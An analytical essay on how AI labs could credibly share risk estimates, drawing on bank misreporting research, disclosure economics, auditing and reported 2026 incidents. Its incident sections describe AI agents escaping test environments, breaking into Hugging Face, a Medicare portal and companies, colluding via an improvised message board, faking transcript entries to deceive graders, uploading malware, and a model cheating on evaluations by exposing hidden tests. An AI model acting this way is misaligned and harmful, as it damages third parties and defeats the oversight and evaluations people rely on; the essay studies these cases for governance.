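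A bank's model can be wrong by accident, particularly in a financial crisis. But the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of their reports to the regulator. Lab A's behaviour might similarly reveal misreporting, for instance if it reported a risk of 0.9% while barring most of its staff from using the model.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos separate bias from honest error by comparing different banks' estimates of the same risk. Several American banks often share one large loan, and each has to estimate the chance that the borrower will default. Differences between their estimates can't come from differences in the borrower. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, the difference was as large as 1 percentage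 point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third. A pool of AI developers could use this method if B and C tested A's model and A tested theirs, but it would have to allow for rivals' bias toward overstating each other's risk.

Banks also report the risk of their trading, usually as the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over a year of 250 trading days, a bank that reports this figure accurately should exceed it two or three times. A bank that exceeds it more than four times needs more capital, and at ten times it needs a third more. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure more often in the next quarter. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators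 most need accurate reports.

According to the business school ESCP, Michael Tröge and Ángel Hernando-Veciana show that LIBOR submissions, though cheap talk, could carry accurate information in normal market conditions because the interests of banks and their lenders overlapped. In a crisis those interests diverged, and LIBOR failed. If this applies to AI, labs might report honestly on ordinary models but start to understate the risk when one of them builds something both very valuable and very dangerous.

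### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

Banks and AI labs both make judgements in which they have a stake, but the direction of their bias may differ. During the crisis, every LIBOR bank wanted to look safe, so the false answers were all biased in the same direction and discarding the extremes didn't help. In a pool of AI labs, A would understate the risk of its model and B would overstate it. If A reports 0.9%, B reports 10% and C honestly reports 3%, a pool that discards the highest and lowest answers is left with 3%. But the result then depends on C, and if C is about to release a similar model and also reports 0.9%, the pool approves A's release.

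Most of what is known about the banks' lies comes from analyzing a large number of their reports. Bonaldi's estimate uses about 13,000, one from each of 16 banks on every working day for more than three years. If three AI labs each released four models a year and all three reported on every release, they would need more than 350 years to produce as many. A pool would therefore have too few reports to reveal the sort of clustering that Snider and Youle found.

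Economists could also compare the banks' answers with actual loans and defaults. Begley and colleagues had a new test of each bank's honesty every trading day. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a test, so the nearest substitute is probably smaller events that labs could also forecast, such as how often outsiders will get past a model's safeguards in its first month. A lab that kept underestimating these would be less believable about the larger risk, but another lab could forecast the small events honestly and still understate the larger risk.

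LIBOR misreporting did harm by moving money from some firms to others, and regulators had years to respond. Barclays' traders were asking for favourable submissions by 2005, investigations began several years later, and the first big fine came in 2012. The banks survived to pay their fines, and the threat of more fines deterred others from misreporting. If an AI lab hid a 3% risk of catastrophe and the catastrophe happened, a fine might come too late to matter.

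## What AI developers have reported about their own risks

Regulators know that Barclays misreported its borrowing costs in November 2007 because they have both the rate its staff believed and the rate they submitted. Outsiders don't have both figures for an AI lab's risk estimate. But in 2026 several labs had to decide how to report concrete incidents, in which AI models they were testing got onto the internet and broke into outside organisations' computers. The recorded dates show how long each lab took to find out and how long it then took to tell anyone.

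### When the labs knew and whom they told

In most of these cases, a lab was testing a model's hacking ability in an exercise the lab thought was isolated from the internet. The exception involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics.

| Break-in (2026) | Happened | Lab knew | Lab told those affected | How the public found out |
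|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister announced it in late September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
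| Anthropic model, fourth case | January | August | By September | Anthropic announced it in September |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reported it; Google confirmed it on 18 September |

Much of the delay came before the labs knew anything had happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later.

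Anthropic found its first three cases within a day of starting to look (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It started looking only because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a batch that contained a fourth case. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

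All four of Anthropic's cases happened during tests it regularly runs before releasing a model. If lab A had unread transcripts like these, it could tell the pool in good faith that its tests had turned up nothing alarming. Rewarding honesty wouldn't help B and C then, but a rule about how thoroughly A must search might.

### Withholding and delay

Google and Anthropic learned of similar break-ins during cybersecurity tests at about the same time, but Anthropic disclosed them sooner. Both companies had used a testing firm called Irregular, and in both cases a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic went public six days after it found the break-ins. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only about seven weeks later, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during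 cybersecurity test*.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test. Google said it had informed the companies and federal authorities, but it withheld the news from the public. It didn't think an announcement was necessary because the model had stopped before doing damage and its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

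Whether a model did any damage is a poor criterion for what developers report to a pool, though it may be a sensible one for deciding whether to alarm customers. If a model guesses a password and gets into a real company's network, that is evidence about its risk even if it changes nothing there. Unless the pool's rules required A to report near misses, B and C would know no more than the public.

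OpenAI was late to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

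Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said the company had since learned that giving people partial information early is better (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

By 18 September, OpenAI had set itself deadlines of six business days to publicly disclose such incidents if they were ready for disclosure and 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have passed on 28 August, nearly two weeks before OpenAI emailed anyone in Australia. OpenAI could argue that this case needed more than a minor investigation.

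The government also influenced the timing of public disclosure. An official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement. The date a lab tells its victims is therefore a better measure of its candour than the date the public finds out.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another independent safety group, published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after six days on OpenAI's premises. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was not part of the investigation.

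OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat on a hacking test by finding or stealing the solutions, and treats Hugging Face as one of the places where they looked. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another on a message board they had improvised. It concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring software, which they wrongly assumed would also check how they had got the answers.

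On METR's reading, about 700 agents joined an attack on a third party to deceive the system supervising them, which is a more worrying sign than stealing test answers. OpenAI says that agents tried to trick the automated graders, but that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI also says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, although every case it found was a small experiment. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use separate logs.

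OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Impossible tasks seem less rare than this implies, since OpenAI's own figures show that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

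METR could not settle whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave that question out. OpenAI chose the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

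METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but its published account may be gentler than one by an investigator who did not need to be invited back.

OpenAI's report on the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face left out details that would have helped readers judge for themselves. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. It also uses a hypothetical message between agents instead of the real ones that OpenAI's staff had already shown at a conference.

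### How Anthropic's assessment changed

In July, Anthropic said that its models' break-ins were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test set-up more than the models' own tendencies. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to treat the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic also listed differences from OpenAI's case, including that its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

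In September, Anthropic took back much of this. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and that they were reckless. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had written.

Its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that this was not a simulation, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had stopped its attack in the original run, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

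Anthropic also rated the three models' behavior on a color scale from green to red, and called the ratings subjective. Mythos 5 received two red ratings, one for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real and one for disregarding what that meant for its actions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

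Anthropic says the break-ins were more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Its audits before release had not detected such behaviour.

Anthropic's first account was too mild, which made the company look better than it should have. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose, which is plausible, because it published within a week and later issued a correction that hurt its reputation somewhat. But honest mistakes made in a hurry should sometimes make a lab look worse than it is. If a lab's first accounts nearly always turned out to be too mild, the other labs in a pool could reasonably suspect it of deliberately softening them, though they would need many more than one or two corrections to tell.

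OpenAI waited a month to check its facts about Medicare, while Anthropic published in six days and got its interpretation wrong. A pool could avoid this tradeoff between speed and accuracy by asking each lab for the facts within days and its interpretation later.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Labs have also stopped work because of these incidents. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs that its models might have reached the internet. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. Five days later it stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

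A pause is better evidence than a statement because the developer gives something up. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model it paused, and only a few of its staff used it, so OpenAI lost research time but no sales. It gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a planned product.

OpenAI had been less cautious without outside scrutiny. On 5 July, before the attack, its staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and changed how agents could use it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI responded far more strongly after 20 July, partly because it knew much more by then, but Hugging Face had also publicly disclosed the intrusion.

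Even an expensive pause shows only that a lab's estimate of the risk is above some threshold. In the running example, A holds back if it believes the risk is above 8%. Suppose recent scandals mean that releasing a model with known flaws would lose A customers worth 6 of the 8 it stood to gain. Then A would hold back at any risk above 2%. An outsider who saw A shelve the model and didn't know about the customers it would lose would think A was far more worried about catastrophe than it was.

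A lab that releases a model or resumes its tests may have judged the risk to be low, or it may have judged the risk to be high and decided that the gain was worth it, so readers can't infer its risk estimate from that decision alone.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Critics such as Aidan Gomez and Andrew Ferguson suspect that the labs' warnings are meant to impress buyers and investors or to shut out smaller rivals. Parts of OpenAI's report fit this suspicion. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, predicts that criminals will soon use such groups, and recommends more use of AI for defence, which it sells. It then says that the instructions and software around its released products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

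This is the mix of alarm and reassurance that would suit lab A best, though both claims may still be true.

The other cases are harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic said its models broke in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare break-in was "not super-sophisticated" and that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". The Australian government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone broke the law, and it now has more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If break-ins like these helped to sell models or shares, Google would have had a reason to announce its own.

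However, this evidence concerns incidents, while the critics mostly object to speeches and lobbying. A lab could exaggerate the long-term danger of AI to attract investors and still be reluctant to admit that its agent had broken into a government website.

### What a disclosure reveals about belief

How much credit a lab deserves for reporting bad news depends on whether it could have kept the news secret. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so they might well have identified OpenAI without its help. But Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed its models either.

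Suppose that half of all labs are candid and always disclose, and that the other half disclose only when they expect someone to find out. If a lab of the second kind would disclose a case like Hugging Face 90% of the time, disclosure raises the chance that a lab is candid from 50% to only 53%. If it would disclose a case like Medicare 20% of the time, disclosure raises the chance to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that the Medicare email, though late, is stronger evidence of OpenAI's candour than its prompt admission about Hugging Face.

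Others can confirm break-ins from their own records, but a lab that reports them candidly might still distort its estimate of catastrophic risk. No internal risk estimates from these cases are public, so there are none to compare with what the labs published. Google's silence doesn't show how dangerous it thought Gemini was, and Anthropic could have sincerely held each of its two views at the time it published that view.

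A lab's beliefs are also hard to establish when its staff know different things. On 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still hadn't grasped what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led it to respond earlier. If a pool had asked OpenAI on 30 June whether its agents could get out of their test environment, the honest answer would have depended on which employees responded.

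## Sharing test evidence instead of risk probabilities

If a pool had asked OpenAI for its test records in June 2026, its results would have depended less on which employees replied than if it had asked employees for their opinions.

Records also limit what a lab can claim. A lab can report a risk of 0.9% whatever it believes, but it can't easily fake a transcript of a model passing a test that the model failed. Economists call such records verifiable evidence, and in the simplest economic models, even withholding them doesn't help the lab.

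### Why silence gives a lab away

Suppose five labs have models with harm levels from 1 (the safest) to 5, and each lab can prove its own level with test records. Each wants the others to think its model is safe. If no lab discloses anything, the others have to assume that each model is average, which is a 3. The lab at level 1 does better by proving its level. The four silent labs now average 3.5, so the lab at level 2 looks worse than it is and discloses too. The process continues up the scale:

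| Labs that have disclosed | Level the others assume for each silent lab |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 4 | 5 |

The lab at level 5 can stay silent, but everyone knows its level anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but can't misreport any. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Applied to labs, it shows that no lab can end up looking more dangerous than it is, because it could always publish its evidence instead. The others' estimates must also be right on average, since they know how labs behave. So no lab can look safer than it is either, because that would make the average estimate of risk too low.

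The strength of a lab's motive to mislead doesn't matter when labs share verifiable evidence. A lab desperate to release discloses for the same reason as one that is only mildly keen, whereas with unverifiable reports, a lab whose bias was a quarter of the scale could convey nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that the original papers assume every lab wants to push the others' beliefs in the same direction. That assumption may not hold for a lab that wants investors to admire its model's hacking skill and the pool to think the model harmless, if both see the same transcript.

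Proof of a model's risk can greatly improve the yes-or-no decision to approve it. In the earlier example, the pool blocked all 100 models. If labs could prove their models' risk, the pool would approve the 50 safest and block the rest.

Unravelling depends on listeners assuming the worst about withheld information, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model when the salesman leaves something out. Companies that work together regularly may find it awkward to treat another member's silence as a sign of bad results, so a pool might do better with a fixed rule that blocks a release when evidence is missing.

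### Rivals who reveal what a lab hides

A less suspicious pool can still learn the truth if someone other than A holds the evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied decision-makers who depend on what interested parties choose to show them. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for background knowledge and strategic sophistication. Economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

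Together, labs A and B meet this condition. Suppose the pool's initial estimate of the risk from A's model is 1.5%. If the true risk is lower, A wants to prove it, and if it is higher, B does. B's hostility made its unverifiable reports worthless, but it also motivates B to look hard for proof. C is less useful if it is about to release a similar model, because it would rather not reveal flaws that its own model shares.

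But B can only reveal evidence it has. A's transcripts are on A's computers, so B would need access to A's model to gather its own evidence.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling also fails if a silent lab might have no evidence. A lab with bad evidence can pretend to have none, because a lab that really has none can't prove it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) attributes an early version of this result to Ronald Dye, who in 1985 studied a party that may or may not hold evidence.

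Suppose only half of the labs at each harm level have run the test. Labs at levels 1 to 3 disclose their results if they have them, and labs at levels 4 and 5 hide theirs. Of all labs, 50% are silent because they have no results, and their average level is 3. Another 20% are hiding a 4 or a 5. The average level of a silent lab is (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5) ÷ 0.7, or about 3.4, so the worst lab looks only a little worse than average if it stays silent. A lab at level 4 has reason to disclose only if more than 83% of labs have run the test, and a lab at level 5 has no reason to disclose unless all of them have.

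Anthropic recently said nothing about its models' break-ins because it didn't yet know about them, while Google knew about Gemini's and chose not to announce them. Outsiders couldn't tell from the companies' silence which of them knew.

A pool could remove the excuse by requiring each lab to run a particular test before any release and to announce the test in advance. It would also have to decide what happens to untested models. If it would approve them, testing can only hurt A's chances of approval, so A does better not to test, but if it blocks them, testing can only help.

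Labs may also stay silent because disclosure exposes trade secrets. Suppose that publishing its proof harms each lab as much as looking 0.8 of a level more dangerous would. Starting from silence, the labs at levels 1, 2 and 3 still disclose. The lab at level 4 would gain only 0.5 of a level by separating itself from the lab at level 5, so it stays silent and the pool can't tell them apart. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about the harm from disclosure matters as well as its size, and can lead to systematic disclosure of unfavourable news. A lab that publishes bad news may therefore just have few trade secrets at stake, and the pool shouldn't assume it is unusually candid.

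### Choosing which tests to report

A lab can run a test many times and share only the good results. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time by luck. If the pool thinks the two are equally likely and sees the lab's model pass once, it raises its estimate that the model is safe to 82%. But a dangerous model that takes the test ten times has an 89% chance of passing at least once. If the pool knew that the lab had made ten attempts and shown it one pass, it would put the chance that the model is safe at only 53%.

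Milgrom considers a similar case, in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every other item is no better than the worst one reported. This assumption protects a buyer who knows how many items exist, but B and C don't know how many times A ran a test.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed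 only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average.

The site also didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the version the public could use. A pool would need to check that A's test results came from the exact model A planned to release.

Singh and colleagues recommend banning companies from withdrawing scores and limiting how many versions each can test privately at once, for example to three. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and that they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. They also launched private versions themselves to measure the advantage of private testing.

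Companies wanted high scores on Chatbot Arena because it measures how much people like a model's answers. A lab seeking a pool's approval would similarly choose to report its lowest score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Even if a lab reports every result, it can train its model specifically for the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

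Keeping the test tasks private reduces this problem. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, for NeurIPS 2026) models a developer that wants the highest score it can get. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks and has no reason to prepare for others. If the evaluator picks tasks at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for anything it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

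This advantage fades as developers see more of the tasks. In the model, the upper limit on how far the developer's training can drift from what society needs grows in proportion to

m ÷ (m + F)

Here m is the number of tasks the developer has seen, and F is the number of tasks that exist. With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the drift but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep finding new tasks. Labs in a pool couldn't write the private questions together, because each would then know what its own model would face.

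### What others can check and what remains a judgement

Lab A could give the pool several kinds of evidence, each of which would settle some questions and leave others open.

| Item | What B and C can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | What the model did in those runs | Whether it would act the same way outside a test |
| Server logs | Which systems the model reached, and when | Whether a fix will stop it next time |
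| Reproducible evaluations | The score, by running the test again | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Incident records | Dates and damage, partly from the victims' own records | How close the incident came to something worse |
| Chance of catastrophe | Nothing directly | The whole estimate |

Transcripts can also be wrong even when the lab is honest. In the Hugging Face attack, some of the agents faked entries in their transcripts. B and C would have to consider whether A or its model had tampered with the record.

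In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different results from the same set of runs, depending on how it scored the model's cheating (METR, 2026). The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

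| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as a failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

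A lab could honestly report any of these numbers. It might choose 11 hours to reassure a pool, or 270 to impress customers. With the transcripts, B and C could calculate all three and see what A had left out, but they would still have to decide how to interpret the cheating. It might mean that the model couldn't do the task properly, or that it was good at getting around restrictions, which is one of the abilities that worry people most.

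METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and did not reach the critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, so the conclusion depended partly on the company whose model METR was judging.

METR also found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry that they had learned to hide it. That worry is reasonable, but it's a problem for unravelling, which requires everyone to agree on which results are good news. If a clean transcript could come from either a safe model or one that hides its misbehaviour well, A can't be sure that disclosing it will make its model look safer.

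Going from agreed evidence to a probability of catastrophe is even harder. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking it into smaller failures and giving each a probability. This works because they can identify most of the ways a reactor can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier AI systems have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings, so nobody can list their possible failures in the same way. Laws and codes call for labs to assess these risks, but experts don't agree on the best method.

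Suppose the pool accepts, based on A's records, that 10% of determined attackers would get past the model's safeguards. A thinks there is a 30% chance that such an attacker will try, and a 10% chance that the harm would then spread widely, so it estimates the risk at 0.3%. B puts these chances at 90% and 50%, and gets 4.5%. A's estimate is below the pool's 1% limit and B's is above it, even though they agree on all the test evidence.

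A's word is cheap talk again within that range. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, proves that in a broad class of models, evidence sorts the possibilities into groups, and communication within each group works like cheap talk. His proof assumes that the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is, which holds for A as long as the risk is below its break-even point of 8%. Evidence therefore helps the pool most if it puts the whole range on one side of the limit. If A's records ruled out any risk above 0.8%, the pool could approve the release without determining the exact figure.

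### Labs testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had released, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could run its tests.

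Each company reported both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models, unlike lab B, which calls every rival model dangerous. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's findings that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too readily helped simulated users who asked for things such as recipes for improvised bombs. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests for made-up facts.

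We can learn little from this exercise about how rivals would behave when a release was at stake. All the models were already public, so a bad result couldn't delay their release, and OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the results came out. The companies also exchanged results before publishing, to avoid major misunderstandings. Each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave it a reason to be fair or polite.

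Tests can also favour one lab without anyone intending it. For one test, OpenAI reused prompts that its testers had designed to exploit weaknesses in particular models, so the prompts could have missed weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI said it expected Claude's strong results for that reason. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Anthropic left out o3-pro, which didn't work with Anthropic's tools, and couldn't run tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. If B tested A's model with tools built for its own model, A and B could honestly disagree about what the results meant.

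In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed that leading labs get a week or two of early access to review each other's new models. The government would act only if a company failed to fix a security problem that others had flagged. Musk said "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Members of the Frontier Model Forum don't share unreleased models with each other, and xAI isn't a member.

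Milgrom and Roberts's theory supports Musk's idea, because a rival has a motive to look for flaws. Suppose there is a 20% chance that A's model has a serious flaw, and a lab that looks hard finds such a flaw 70% of the time. If B and C search independently and report nothing, the chance that the model is flawed falls to 2.2%. If C would hide any flaw it found because its own model is similar, only B's search is informative, and the chance is 7%. B couldn't easily invent a flaw, because A could ask for the transcript and repeat the test.

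However, B could exaggerate the importance of a real but minor flaw, and this would be hard to disprove because importance is a matter of judgement. Two weeks may also be too short to find serious flaws. Anthropic's own audits before release missed recklessness that it later found in its models. And early access would show B what A was about to launch, so B could bring forward a competing product. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release, which would avoid showing them to rivals.

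### Trade secrets, misuse and tiered access

Sharing test evidence can do harm that sharing a probability alone can't. A transcript of a model breaking into a server could teach a criminal how to do it, and a log of what A's monitors catch also reveals what they miss. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), details of safeguards such as monitoring systems could reveal specific vulnerabilities, but information about how a lab trains its models to behave generally will not.

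The paper also describes drawbacks for the lab. A lab with weak safety practices may not want anyone to see them, and pressure to publish could discourage it from examining them closely. Rivals could also cite any weaknesses it published to justify their own, much as a marginal-risk clause would let them.

One response is tiered access, which lets some people see more than others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers share prompts, test records or the model itself with vetted outsiders who can repeat the study. At a more restricted level, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the danger has fallen. The paper compares this to the practice of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise a drug.

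In a pool, it is particularly useful for labs to disclose what they have withheld. If A can black out parts of a transcript for security reasons, B and C can't tell whether it is hiding a dangerous technique or a bad result, so they can't treat the missing parts as a sign of bad results. If A has to list every item it withholds, they at least know how much is missing, but they would still need someone they trust to read the originals and confirm A's reasons.

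*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that when outsiders review a lab's safety from within, the lab should have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the report. Publishing less would make labs more willing to take part, but people might then wrongly assume that a lab's practices were adequate just because it had agreed to a review.

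A pool would also have to decide whether B's staff could see A's full records. B has the strongest motive to find flaws in A's model, but it would gain the most from learning A's secrets. If only neutral researchers can see the records, A's secrets are safer, but those researchers have less reason to look hard for flaws.

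## Audits and who pays the auditor

An outside auditor could read lab A's records without passing A's secrets to its rivals. But an audit will stop A from understating its risk only if A expects the auditor to have a good enough chance of catching it, and if the penalty is large enough. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which people weigh what they would gain against the chance and severity of punishment. By the same reasoning, A does best to be honest if

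p × F ≥ G

Releasing is worth $8 billion more to A than waiting, so that is A's gain from lying. To deter the lie, the penalty must be at least $8 billion divided by the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters A ($ billion) | Can A pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | Yes |
| 50% | 16 | Yes |
| 20% | 40 | Yes |
| 10% | 80 | Yes |
| 8% | 100 | Only just |
| 5% | 160 | No |
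| 1% | 800 | No |

A has only 100 to lose, so no penalty can deter it if the chance of detection is below 8%. A's own exposure to a catastrophe lowers this threshold a little. When A believes the risk is 3%, the release is worth only 5 to it, so a 5% chance of detection would be enough. The largest LIBOR fine, $3.5 billion, wouldn't deter A even if detection were certain.

Smaller developers are harder to deter. A lab worth 20 that stands to gain 8 by misreporting will be honest only if the chance of detection is at least 40%. A start-up that will go bankrupt without a successful release has almost nothing to lose, so a fine hardly matters to it.

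Audits take time and money, so the pool also has to decide which reports to check. Robert Townsend studied a similar problem in 1979. A lender can't see a borrower's profit without paying for an inspection, and the borrower can gain by claiming it made too little to repay its loan. The lender therefore saves money by inspecting only the borrowers who say they can't repay in full.

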